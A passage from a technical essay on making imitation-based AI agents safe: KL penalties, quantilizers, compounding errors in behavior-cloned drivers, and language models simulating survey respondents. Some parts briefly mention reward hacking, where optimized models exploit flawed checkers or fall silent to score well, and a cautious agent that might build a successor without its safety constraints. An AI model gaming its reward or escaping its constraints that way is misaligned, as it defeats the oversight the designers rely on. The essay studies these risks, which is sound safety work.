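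The researchers acknowledge that the experiment leaves one step of the theory untested. According to the theory, near-optimal behavior should have a short description because "maximize U" is short. Silence is simple, and probably optimal for this reward, but its optimality isn't what makes it simple. The researchers believe the experiment supports the other steps, namely that an imitator gives some probability to simple behavior that people wouldn't show, and that an optimizer can find and amplify it. They also acknowledge that Mixtral isn't an explicitly Bayesian learner, and that both it and the training process were too weak to show the full failure. The teachers also fell silent almost immediately, rather than waiting for an unprecedented event.

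Cohen and colleagues suggest that their results help explain a pattern that Gao, Schulman and Hilton reported in 2023, in which a language model's true reward first rises and then falls as optimization takes the model further from its starting point. Their explanation is reasonable for the teachers, but scorer errors can produce the same pattern without any copying error, as they do in best-of-n.

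### KL penalties after the experiment

When Cohen and colleagues published the paper at a conference in July 2025, its abstract stated that all leading language models were reinforcement learners with a KL penalty, which was already becoming outdated. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that recent work sometimes omits the penalty, and cites the reports on the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models. *Learning When to Think* (2026) sets the penalty to zero because it limits the exploration a model needs to find new ways of reasoning. A model trained without the penalty has even less to keep it near human behavior, so Cohen and colleagues' criticism of KL penalties is not a reason to drop them.

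The evidence on how much the penalty helps is mixed. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that with an ordinary reward model, training worked much better with a KL penalty than without one. When the researchers retrained the reward model to give cautious scores, the language model did better without the penalty. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained newer models, including Llama-3.1-8B, to score well with a language-model judge. They left out the KL penalty by default because they had not seen it improve performance.

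*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) gives one reason why results might differ. It studies training with automatic checkers that accept some exploits as well as correct answers. A KL penalty keeps the trained model's mix of correct answers and exploits close to the base model's, which helps only if the base model's mix is better than the one training would otherwise reach. In one experiment, training was already moving the model away from exploits, and a stronger penalty lowered its accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

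These experiments show that the penalty's value depends on what the base model contains and on how badly the reward goes wrong. They don't measure how much the base model's behavior differs from people's, or test whether imitators reserve some probability for behavior after unprecedented events.

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with one that asks for help when it is uncertain, but had no practical way to train it. A later paper, *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), uses the same argument about unprecedented events to make an agent more cautious. The agent's true rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but it believes that a reward of −L is possible, where L is very large. For any theory of the world that fits the agent's experience, there is another that agrees with it until an unprecedented event E happens and then predicts −L forever.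 The second theory keeps a share of roughly 2^−K(E) of the agent's belief, where K(E) is the number of bits needed to describe E.

If L is large enough compared with 2^K(E), that small share makes the agent expect a terrible result from causing E. The agent is designed to hand control to a trusted mentor whenever its expected reward falls below −1. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the optimizing part of the agent will then never be the first to cause E. If the mentors have short descriptions and L is large enough, the agent acts only in ways that at least one mentor might.

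More complicated events are harder to protect against. Each extra bit in the description of E doubles both the L that the agent needs and the paper's upper limit on how many times the agent will hand over control for safety. The agent can't distinguish good novelty from bad, so it also avoids simple achievements that are beyond all its mentors. It might build a successor without its safety constraints, which a mentor might be unable to stop. Like the imitator in Theorem 1, it relies on a form of Solomonoff induction that no computer can carry out.

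## Learned drivers and the growth of small errors over time

A copying error can also grow without an optimizer exploiting it. Suppose engineers use behavior cloning to train a network to steer a car, using camera images paired with a human driver's steering. The human keeps to the middle of the lane, so nearly all the images show the road from there. When the network drives, it steers slightly too far right, and the car ends up half a meter off center. The view from there is rare in the training data, so the network's steering becomes less accurate and the car drifts further. A human would steer back, but the training data contains few examples of that because the human driver rarely needed to.

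The usual training loss barely reflects how small errors grow over time, because it averages over situations that the human driver got into. *LaWanle* (2026), a study of driving models that fail at simple turns, points out that tests on recorded drives and tests in which the model does the driving can rank the same models differently.

### The cost of a longer drive

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the extra penalty from such errors can grow with the square of the drive's length. Here, a drive has T steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1, and ε is the probability that the imitator acts differently from the human at a given step, averaged over the human's own drives.

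1. Until its first error, the imitator is in the same situations as the human. The chance that it makes an error at some point in the drive is therefore at most Tε.
2. After an error, the car may be in situations that the records don't cover. In the worst case it pays the full cost of 1 at every step, or T in total.
3. The expected extra cost is therefore at most Tε × T = T²ε.

With ε at 10⁻⁴ and T at 100, the imitator has a 1% chance of an error with a cost of up to 100, so the expected extra cost is at most 1. If errors had no effect on later steps, the bound would be Tε, or 0.01. For a drive ten times as long, the two bounds are 100 and 0.1.

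The bound is tight because a learner could make all its errors at the start, taking the wrong exit on 1% of drives and incurring the maximum loss at all 100 steps of those drives. In a less extreme example from Kääriäinen (2006), one mistake makes every later step wrong until a second mistake cancels it. With the same ε, its formula gives about 0.5 wrong steps out of 100 and 47 out of 1,000.

### Labeling the learner's own mistakes

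Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Engineers first train the network on the human's drives. They then let the network drive, ask the human what the right steering would have been in each situation it reached, add the answers to the records and train again. After several rounds, the records cover the situations that the network's errors lead to.

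The extra cost is then at most about uTε, where ε is now the error rate in situations the learner itself reaches. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the drive if the human takes over immediately afterward. If the human can always recover at a cost of 3 or less, the extra cost in the example above is at most about 0.03. But if one wrong action can send the car off a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before.

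Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space. Training on more human laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were all very similar. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds of training, and never after 15. They also tested it in Super Mario Bros., where the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. A learner trained only on the program's demonstrations often got stuck against obstacles, because it had never seen how to get free.

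A quantilizer built on the trained network favors high-scoring actions, so it would reach other situations. To cover those, engineers would have to record what the human would do in them while the quantilizer was driving, or let the quantilizer hand control back to the human.

### When behavior cloning avoids the growth

DAgger requires a human on call. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that ordinary behavior cloning can sometimes do as well without one. They treat each complete drive as a single outcome and compare the imitator's distribution over drives with the human's. Their measure is the squared Hellinger distance,

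H² = Σ (√p̂(d) − √p(d))²,

where the sum is over all possible drives d. Suppose the learner chooses among M candidate policies by minimizing the log loss on n recorded drives. With probability at least 1 − δ, the result satisfies

H² ≤ 2 ln(M/δ)/n.

If the human always does the same thing in the same situation, the imitator's expected extra cost is at most 4C·H², where C is the most that a whole drive can cost. The length of the drive does not appear in this bound. The proof uses the fact that the imitator's drive and the human's are identical until the first error, so the chance of an error somewhere in the drive is the same whichever of them is driving.

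This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell. Longer drives give the learner more steps to learn from, and training with log loss uses those steps efficiently. For a fixed number of drives, ε can therefore fall roughly in proportion to 1/T, so T²ε grows only in proportion to T. Foster and colleagues also imitated trained programs on a simulated walking task and an Atari game. Relative to those programs, the imitators did no worse on longer tasks than on shorter ones.

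The result requires three assumptions. The first is realizability, meaning that one of the candidate policies is exactly the human's. The second is that the learner uses the same policy at every step, as most learned drivers do; otherwise ln M grows with T. The third is that the human always acts the same way in the same situation. Otherwise, the extra cost may shrink only as 1/√n, and the number of drives needed can grow with T² when every step can cost up to 1.

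One recent success roughly fits these conditions. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) describes a small network trained on about 3.3 hours of driving by a simulator's autopilot, which is probably more consistent than a person. The network drove for hours on empty roads without a collision. It sometimes got back onto the road after large deviations, although its training data contained no recoveries.

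### Drivers the model can't represent

The policies a network can represent are unlikely to include a real driver's. A driver remembers the cyclist who was in the mirror a moment ago, but a network that sees only the current image cannot. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) compared how well observations of different ages predicted a human demonstrator's next action in 90 simulated robot tasks (*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*). The best predictor was an observation from ten steps earlier, not the current one.

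When the human's policy is not among the candidates, the error can again grow with T. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) prove that minimizing the log loss can then select a policy whose H² is about T times that of the best candidate. With T at 1,000, the selected policy might have an H² of around 0.1 when the best candidate's is 10⁻⁴. Any training method that adds up a separate loss for each step has the same weakness. Another known method avoids it but is impractical to compute. Rohatgi and colleagues also show that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can entirely remove the growth for one simple family of models.

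*To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that errors grew strongly with task length under behavior cloning and more weakly under DAgger. Foster and colleagues had found little growth in similar tasks where the model class included the expert. The comparison suggests that errors grow mainly because the model can't represent the expert, rather than because it has too little data.

### Steering angles and other continuous actions

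The Hellinger guarantee also fails for a consistent human who chooses from a continuous range of actions. The imitator will almost never choose exactly the human's steering angle, so H² takes its largest possible value, 2, even if every angle is off by only a thousandth of a degree. Engineers can measure the average difference in angle instead, but a small average difference on the human's drives doesn't guarantee that the imitator will drive well.

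Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that, in the worst case, an imitator's performance over T steps falls short of the human's by at least an amount proportional to 1.05^T times its error on the human's own drives. The factor 1.05^T is about 130 at 100 steps, though the shortfall stops growing once it reaches a ceiling. The proof covers imitators that steer by a smooth rule based on the current situation, with any random variation the same in every situation. The result holds even if the car settles quickly after any disturbance, both under the human's control and with no steering at all.

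The proof uses two possible cars, each with a human who steers it well. Each human's steering style would make the other car unstable, and the learner can't tell from the records which car it has. Copying the human's responses closely may therefore destabilize the car, while leaving the wheel alone keeps it stable but no longer imitates the human.

More complicated policies can avoid this problem. One option is action chunking, in which the policy commits to several actions at a time. Another is a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually refining random noise and can vary them more in some situations than in others. Simple behavior cloning can also avoid the problem if the human's drives are spread widely enough around the usual path. But Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the car is unstable without steering, no method that learns only from recorded drives can avoid exponential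 error growth in every case.

Engineers can also round the steering angles to a limited set of values, which lets them use the log loss again. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, study this rounding, which has nothing to do with quantilizers despite the similar name. For a human whose actions vary, they bound the extra cost by a constant times

T·√(ln(M/δ)/n) + T²·ε_q,

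where ε_q is the average rounding error. More drives shrink the first term but not the second. The bound assumes that the car recovers from small disturbances, that the candidates include the human's rounded policy, and that a small change in the car's position changes each candidate's action probabilities only slightly.

The rounding scheme matters too. Cao and Xie construct a learned scheme whose average error on the human's drives is tiny, but it leads the car into very different situations, with a large penalty at nearly every step. They recommend dividing the range of angles into bins when the human drives consistently, because this limits the error everywhere instead of only on average.

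### Measured drift in cars and robots

These theorems mostly describe worst cases. *Lao Siji* (2026) tests versions of openpilot, a driver-assistance program, in 3D reconstructions of real scenes. The baseline had extra training on recorded drives only, while the final version also learned from its own driving. In 80 scenes with turns, the baseline left its route in 21 and ended up off the road in 14, compared with 3 and 6 for the final version.

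The final version's timing still drifted from the human's. *Lao Siji* compares the two for 35 front collisions that were the car's fault. In 31 of them, the car was ahead of the human, by a median of two seconds, or about 28 meters at 50 km/h. Two speed rules in the system may have contributed to this.

Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, added a small error to a single action in each of twelve simulated robot tasks and tracked how far the robot strayed from its original path. When the robot replayed the rest of a human demonstration, the error grew by a median of about 0.9% per step for moving a can and 1.7% for fitting a nut onto a peg. At those rates, an error grows by about 24% and 50%, respectively, over the 24 steps measured.

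Goyal found that in most states the change in error was too small or too uncertain to classify. In the remaining states, errors grew more often than they shrank. Letting a trained policy choose a new action at every step rarely turned growth into clear shrinkage, although a human demonstrator would have seen the error and corrected it. The growth was usually fastest in the first few steps, so the rates can't be extrapolated to long tasks.

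### Ratios multiply over a drive

We can apply the cost bound to a whole drive by treating the drive as one long action. Its probability is the product of the driver's action probabilities at each step and the probabilities of how the road and traffic respond. The response probabilities are the same for the human and the imitator, so they cancel in the likelihood ratio, which leaves the product of the ratios for each step. An imitator that overstates the probability of the human's action by 1% at each of 1,000 steps overstates the probability of the whole drive by a factor of 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000.

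For example, suppose a car is too close to the one in front. At each step, the human has a 1% chance of backing off, and the imitator has a 0.01% chance. The imitator therefore stays too close with a probability of 0.9999 instead of 0.99, so R for a single step is only 1.01. But the human stays too close for 1,000 steps in a row only about once in 23,000 times, while the imitator does so about 90% of the time.

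If an imitator takes a rare human action a hundred times less often than the human does, the cost bound for a single choice hardly changes. Over a long drive, the same error can ruin the bound if the rare action is a correction. This growth doesn't require unfamiliar situations, since the imitator in the example makes the same small error at every step. DAgger would help here only by providing more examples of the human backing off.

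### Quantilizing each step or the whole policy

The effect of selecting actions by proxy utility also multiplies across decisions. Suppose a car meets 20 amber lights, the human independently speeds through each with a probability of one half, and the proxy utility rewards early arrival. A quantilizer applied to each decision with q = 0.5 speeds through all 20, which the human would do about once in a million drives. If the quantilizer instead chose once among policies for the entire drive, with the same q, it could make that outcome at most twice as likely as the human does. The table compares these factors with the one from copying error.

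| Steps | 1% copying error at every step | Selection at every step, q = 0.5 | One selection among whole policies, q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.2 | 1 million | 2 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 10³⁰ | 2 |
| 1,000 | 21,000 | 10³⁰¹ | 2 |

Selecting at every step is safe in one special case, which Taylor considered. If the steps are independent and their hidden costs add up, the total expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, however many steps there are. The steps in driving are not independent, because each action affects the situations that follow.

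Choosing among whole policies is difficult when there are too many to list. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) completes a method that avoids listing them. Quantilal control applies to Markov decision processes, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. It requires finitely many states and actions, known transition probabilities, and a reward for each state, with later rewards counting for less.

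Each state, rather than each action, has a hidden penalty. The designers assume only that the human's expected total penalty is at most 1. The quantilal policy maximizes expected reward minus η times the largest expected penalty consistent with this assumption, where η represents how much the designers care about hidden harm.

As in Taylor's proof, an adversary would put the whole penalty on the state where the agent spends the most time relative to the human. If the agent spends 3% of its time in a state and the human spends 1%, the ratio is 3. The largest such ratio is the worst expected penalty. Because the ratio uses total time in each state, the worst expected penalty doesn't automatically grow by a factor of 1/q at every step.

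At least one quantilal policy depends only on the current state, though it may have to choose at random. Kosoy shows that a computer can find an exact one in time polynomial in the size of the problem. But the state has to include everything the penalty depends on. For example, if following too closely is dangerous only after 1,000 steps, the state needs a step counter.

Quantilal control limits the harm from selection but not from copying error. In the tailgating example, the imitator is still 21,000 times as likely as the human to reach a count of 1,000.

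### Rare crashes under a whole-drive guarantee

The Hellinger bound of Foster and colleagues covers whole drives at once, so a designer doesn't need to multiply errors over the steps. However, it gives little protection against rare disasters. For any set B of drives, such as those that end in a crash,

p̂(B) ≤ (√p(B) + H)².

We can see why by treating the square roots of the probabilities as the coordinates of two vectors, one for the human and one for the imitator. The distance between the vectors is H, and keeping only the coordinates for drives in B can't increase it. On those coordinates, the vectors have lengths √p(B) and √p̂(B), which therefore differ by at most H.

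If H² is 10⁻⁴ and the human crashes once in a billion drives, the imitator could crash as often as about once in 10,000 drives. Replacing the human with one who never crashes would lower this limit by less than 1%, because the limit cannot fall below H².

Lowering the floor takes many recorded drives. If a learner chooses among just 220 candidate policies, the bound on H² requires about 200,000 recorded drives to guarantee an H² of 10⁻⁴ with 99% confidence, and about 20 billion to guarantee 10⁻⁹. A neural network can represent vastly more than 220 policies, and these figures also assume that one of the candidates is exactly the human's. If crashes score well, selecting even once among whole drives with q = 0.01 could raise the crash rate from one in 10,000 drives to one in 100.

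## Language models standing in for people in surveys and experiments

Researchers can observe the range of human responses more fully in surveys and psychology experiments than in driving, where two people are almost never in exactly the same situation. They put the same question to hundreds or thousands of people, see how the answers divide, and check whether a language model's answers divide in the same way. Companies already sell simulated respondents as a cheap replacement for real ones, which has prompted many such checks.

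Most of these studies measure whether the model gets the average answer right, and many also measure whether its answers vary as much as people's do. Very few examine rare answers, although the cost bound depends most on them.

### Centaur, a model of choices in experiments

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to predict what people do in psychology experiments. They transcribed 160 experiments into plain text, covering 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in gambling, memory, learning and other tasks. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on data from 90% of the participants. The training loss counted only the people's choices, not the surrounding text, so this was large-scale behavior cloning.

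On the other 10% of participants, Centaur's average loss was 0.44 nats per choice, equivalent to giving the actual choice a probability of about 64%. The loss was 0.58 (56%) for the original Llama and 0.56 (57%) for the specialized models that psychologists use for each task. As with search in chess, the improvement sets a minimum for the original model's error, so Llama's forward KL from the participants must have been at least 0.14 nats per choice. Centaur's forward KL is unknown.

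Binz and colleagues also ran Centaur through entire experiments, feeding its own choices back to it. One of these experiments distinguishes people who plan ahead from people who repeat whatever was rewarded last time. Centaur's simulated participants included both types and mixtures of the two, as the human group did, so it hadn't just learned the behavior of an average participant.

Critics mainly object to calling Centaur a model of human cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it models behavior without modeling cognition, because it includes no mechanism for the choices and could probably fit any sufficiently regular data, human or not. A quantilizer needs only a copy of behavior, so this is no reason to avoid Centaur on tasks like those in its training data. But without a known mechanism, it is hard to predict when Centaur would stop matching people on other tasks. *Taming the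 Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also argues that Centaur's test results can't be interpreted without carefully examining its training data.

### Copies of particular people

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, tried to simulate 1,052 individual American adults. An AI interviewed each of them for about two hours about their lives and opinions. The participants also filled in surveys, played five economic games for real money and took part in five published experiments. Two weeks later they answered the same questions again. In the current version of the paper, Claude Opus 5.5 received information about one person at a time and predicted that person's answers to questions it had not seen them answer.

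| Measure | Model given demographics only | Model given interview and surveys | The people themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching answers on the General Social Survey | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% (two weeks later) |
| Error in the average answer, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Spread of answers, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |
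| Error in predicted game choices, on a scale of 0 to 1 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.21 (two weeks later) |

The interviews and surveys clearly helped except in the games, where the error was no lower than from predicting the group's average choice for everyone (0.28). The simulated players stayed too close to the choices that would earn them the most money. The games are the part of the study closest to what a quantilizer needs, because they record what people did when something was at stake.

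An earlier version of this work became well known for reporting 85% accuracy, which was the model's accuracy divided by how often participants repeated their own answers two weeks later. This division makes accuracy look higher. In the current data, predicting the most common answer for everyone matches 59.3% of answers, which the same division would raise to 75%.

A model can predict people's answers more accurately than people reproduce their own. Suppose someone answers yes to a question 89% of the time, independently on each occasion. Two of their answers will agree about 80% of the time (0.89² + 0.11²), but a model that always predicts yes will be right 89% of the time. The gap between 72.8% and the best possible accuracy may therefore be wider than the table suggests.

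A second group ran a harder test with a public dataset. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025) describes the original survey, in which 2,058 Americans answered 500 questions over an average of 2.4 hours. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited these people back for 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes, on topics from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation. GPT-4.1 predicted each person's new answers from their earlier ones.

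Peng and colleagues defined accuracy as 1 minus the average distance between the predicted and actual answers, as a fraction of the scale. By this measure, hundreds of answers from each person added almost nothing. The simulated people, or "digital twins", that used those answers scored 0.748, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.746 with only the person's demographics and 0.734 with no information about the person. Random answers scored 0.629.

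Details beyond demographics helped more with ranking people. The correlation between twins' and humans' answers, which measures whether people who answer higher than others have twins who do too, averaged 0.20, compared with 0.145 for demographics alone. The average answer was off by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from surveying only ten people. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not do better overall.

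Park and colleagues got better results, possibly because they used a more recent model, had interviews as well as surveys, and took most of their questions from a well-known survey of attitudes, whereas many of the questions in the other study were new.

Repeating a simulation can't show whether it matches human behavior. *Consistently Wrong*, an article on the research blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break (2026), describes a study by Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr. They ran the same survey about meat alternatives in three weekly waves, with human respondents and with simulated ones from three model families. The simulated samples could become very good at reproducing their own earlier results without becoming as good at reproducing the human results.

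### Too little variety

In both studies of individuals, the models' answers varied less than people's. The twins' answers had a smaller spread in 154 of the 164 outcomes. *Beyond Averages* (2026) found the same problem in a simulated shopping experiment. Several models predicted well which combinations of brand and promotion would be more popular, with correlations above 0.85. But a simple baseline that ignored the promotions matched the distribution of human answers about how much they would buy better than any of the models did.

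A model that leaves out some of the variety in people's choices usually loosens the cost bound only a little, as other omissions do. If 70% of people choose an option and the model always chooses it, R is about 1.4. The bound loosens more when the model leaves out a correction, such as backing off from the car in front.

### What instruction tuning does

A base model is trained only to predict text. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, which includes instruction tuning (teaching it to follow requests) and often reinforcement learning. Nearly all commercial chatbots are post-trained, and most studies of simulated people use these chatbots.

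If a model copied human writing perfectly, it would assign human text about the same probability, on average, as text it generated itself. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports that base models come close to this, while instruction-tuned models assign human text a much lower probability than their own text. A good copy must pass this test, but passing doesn't prove that a copy is good, since a model can be as unpredictable as people while behaving differently.

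In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) expanded the dataset behind Centaur into Psych-201, which has 26 million responses from 208,021 people. They used it to compare base and post-trained versions of models from three families. Post-training almost always made the human responses less probable under the model.

The effect was small, averaging 0.11 standard deviations for instruction tuning and 0.14 for training in step-by-step reasoning. In Alibaba's Qwen models, however, it grew from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, even though the base models were becoming more human-like. The post-trained models' accuracy also fell, so overconfidence alone can't explain the effect. A model that was merely too sure of the most common human answer would still predict that answer correctly.

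*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict these results. It combined 20 datasets of surveys, moral dilemmas, economic choices and other tasks, and tested how well 45 models predict how a group's answers divide among the options. The score is the percentage by which a model's prediction reduces the total variation distance from the human answers, compared with an even split among the options. A perfect prediction scores 100, and an even split scores 0. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below 0. The best base model scored only 15.9.

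The difference lies largely in how researchers ask. Hu and colleagues asked instruction-tuned models to state the percentages, but for base models they read off the probability of each option. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested two methods on three pairs of models, using 59 four-option survey questions about the economy. The model either answered many times as individual respondents or estimated the percentages directly. The table gives the range of average total variation distances from the human answers (lower is better).

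| Method | Base models | Post-trained versions |
|---|---|---|
| Answering as individuals | 0.25 to 0.27 | 0.37 to 0.46 |
| Estimating the percentages | 0.22 to 0.28 | 0.19 to 0.29 |

An even split among the four options scores 0.27. Post-trained models can therefore often predict roughly how people would answer but don't answer that way themselves. Base models do better when answering as individuals, but by this measure their answers are barely closer to people's than an even split is. They look better on a measure that gives credit for near misses. The human data are from 2019, so some of the error may reflect changes in opinion since then.

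Claude Opus 4.6 had the best estimates, with a distance of 0.14. This would be about 48 on the *SimBench* scale, although the questions are different. A distance of 0.14 is still far too large for the total variation bound to give designers any guarantee, even if they selected only the top tenth of actions.

Whether instruction tuning helps also depends on how much people disagree. Hu and colleagues found that it raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where nearly everyone gives the same answer, and lowered them where opinion is most divided. For a yes-or-no question, tuning starts to lower scores when the split is more even than roughly 76 to 24.

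Training on human behavior can undo some of the change. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) fine-tuned instruction-tuned models on answers people wrote in online forums. The models' answers became harder to distinguish from human ones, and their length and variety moved toward human levels, even on a forum outside the training data. Prompting the models or training them to prefer human answers to their own had less effect.

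### Unfamiliar questions and groups

Simulations seem to work best where the training data already contain the result. Morris, Leff and Enns report in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that one system came within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll on approval of President Trump but was off by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Verasight, which published the report, is a polling firm with a commercial interest in human respondents, but Peng and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested people's tendency to keep a preselected option. Their digital twins showed this tendency strongly in a classic version of the experiment and not at all in a newly designed one, probably because the twins had learned the classic experiment's published result.

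The evidence on Centaur is mixed. It predicted people's behavior better than Llama did in several kinds of experiment missing from its training data, including a gambling task with a different number of options. It also better predicted people's answers to logic questions adapted from the American law school admission test, with a loss of 1.65 against Llama's 1.92. However, if those questions had the test's usual five options, assigning each option a 20% chance would have produced a slightly lower loss of 1.61.

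In the later tests on Psych-201, Centaur again predicted human choices in new tasks better than its base model. But it scored 8.5 on *SimBench*, compared with 16.6 for the ordinary instruction-tuned version of Llama, and digital twins built on Centaur did worse than those built on GPT-4.1.

Hu and colleagues found that models predict stated opinions better than choices, such as which of two gambles to take. Scores also fell when models had to predict a specific group's answers instead of the whole population's. The drop was about 1 point for groups defined by gender and 10 points for groups defined by how religious they are. Groups differ unusually strongly on the questions used for this comparison, so these drops are probably larger than normal.

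Models can also exaggerate how much groups differ. In the study by Grief-Albert and colleagues, post-trained models roughly doubled the differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans, while base models shrank them to about 70% of their true size. Smith (2026) reports in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* that the Pew Research Center also found exaggerated group differences. Some answers that were far from universal among people were nearly universal in the simulation. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), Smith adds that the errors were especially large for Republicans and Black adults.

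### Simulated customers

Developers often test AI agents on simulated users, a use that also tests whether models act like people over a whole conversation. In τ-bench, an agent handles requests from airline passengers and online shoppers, and a language model normally plays the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customers in the same 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout.

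The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with human customers and did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% at best. The simulated customers were more polite than the human ones, gave more information at the start and complained less when something went wrong. For example, 29% of the human customers' messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's.

Zhou and colleagues combined measures of behavior, task success and ratings of the agent into an index from 0 to 100. The best simulator scored 76, while separate groups of people scored 93 when compared with each other. Telling one model about the differences and asking it to behave more like a person lowered its score from 70.9 to 64.6, because some habits became more human but others became less so. The human customers were paid volunteers playing a role, and real customers with money at risk might differ from the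 simulators even more.

Likelihood ratios multiply over a conversation, as they do over a drive. If messages were independent of each other, a person would write ten in a row without a short one about 3% of the time, and GPT-4o would do so about 90% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 1.4 for each message that isn't short and 28 for all ten.

In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues ran the shopping tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulators made moderately difficult tasks look too easy and the hardest ones too hard. They worked worst as substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

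### Answers that few people give

Studies that look beyond common answers suggest that models are worse at predicting less common ones. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) found that simulated respondents were most accurate for people with common answer patterns and least accurate for people with rare ones. On *SimBench*, even the best models often predicted answers about manipulativeness and belief in conspiracy theories less accurately than a guess that gave every option equal probability.

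*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) compares how often people and a model give one uncommon answer. In an earlier study, 201 people had read about an insurance employee whose colleagues gave customers misleading advice. The employee reported the colleagues in some versions and kept quiet in others, and participants explained why in their own words. Between 8.5% and 16.3% of them suggested a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues. Wu and Shi had Gemma 4 12B, a small Google model, complete a sentence about the employee's motive 100 times for each version. At most 1% of its completions named such a wish.

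The model could attribute malicious motives to the employee, and did so in 55% to 93% of completions when Wu and Shi added a sentence giving the employee a grudge. Four recent Claude models, including Fable 5.1, also rated a similar whistleblower's motives as less malicious than people did.

Leaving out malicious explanations doesn't raise R much by itself. When the employee reported the problem internally, 87% of the model's completions gave concern for others as the reason, compared with 49% for people, an overstatement by a factor of 1.8. But suspicion can also be a precaution, so an imitator that rarely shows suspicion might share a password with a stranger more often than a person would.

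None of these scores limits R, because they depend mainly on common answers. The next table shows an invented question on which a model would look almost perfect.

| Answer | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 49.5% |
| B | 30% | 29.7% |
| C | 19.9999% | 19.8% |
| D | 0.0001% | 1% |

The correlation between the two columns is above 0.999, and the total variation distance is 0.01. The model would score 97 by the *SimBench* formula, more than twice the best real score. But R is 10,000. If answer D scores highest on the proxy utility, a 0.01-quantilizer based on the model would choose it every time, while one based on the true human policy would choose it once in 10,000 times.

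Most real surveys and experiments also make the comparison easier for the model by giving people and models the same few options. A model that would sometimes do something no person would do can't show this in a multiple-choice test. It can in free-text answers, but researchers usually sort those into categories chosen in advance, and a harmful answer that nobody expected may not have its own category.

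## Measuring the probability of actions too rare to observe

Engineers don't need to know R to guard against a harm they can define in advance. If they can show that the imitator almost never causes the harm, a quantilizer built on the imitator will rarely cause it either, whatever humans do. A 0.01-quantilizer makes an action at most 100 times as likely as the imitator does, so if the imitator's chance of causing the harm is below one in 100,000 per decision, the quantilizer's chance is below one in 1,000.

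The simplest test is to draw samples from the imitator and check each one for disasters. If the true chance of a disaster is x per sample, then n samples contain no disasters with probability (1 − x)ⁿ, which is 5% when x is about 3/n. So n samples without a disaster show with 95% confidence that the chance is below about 3/n, and showing that it is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 such samples.

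Engineers can check far fewer samples than they draw, because a quantilizer discards most of them. If they rank the 300,000 samples by proxy utility, they need to check only the top 3,000. But this tests only one decision in one situation. If an agent makes a million decisions with a total risk of one in 1,000, the limit is one in a billion per decision, and testing against that limit takes 300 billion clean samples from the imitator.

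Sampling the imitator takes only computing time, and engineers can compute the exact probability it gives to any particular text. They can't do the same for sabotage in general, because countless different texts would carry it out. Records of human behavior are much scarcer than samples from the imitator and don't include probabilities, so most research on rare behavior measures only p̂, the imitator's probability.

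### Estimating rare outputs from fewer samples

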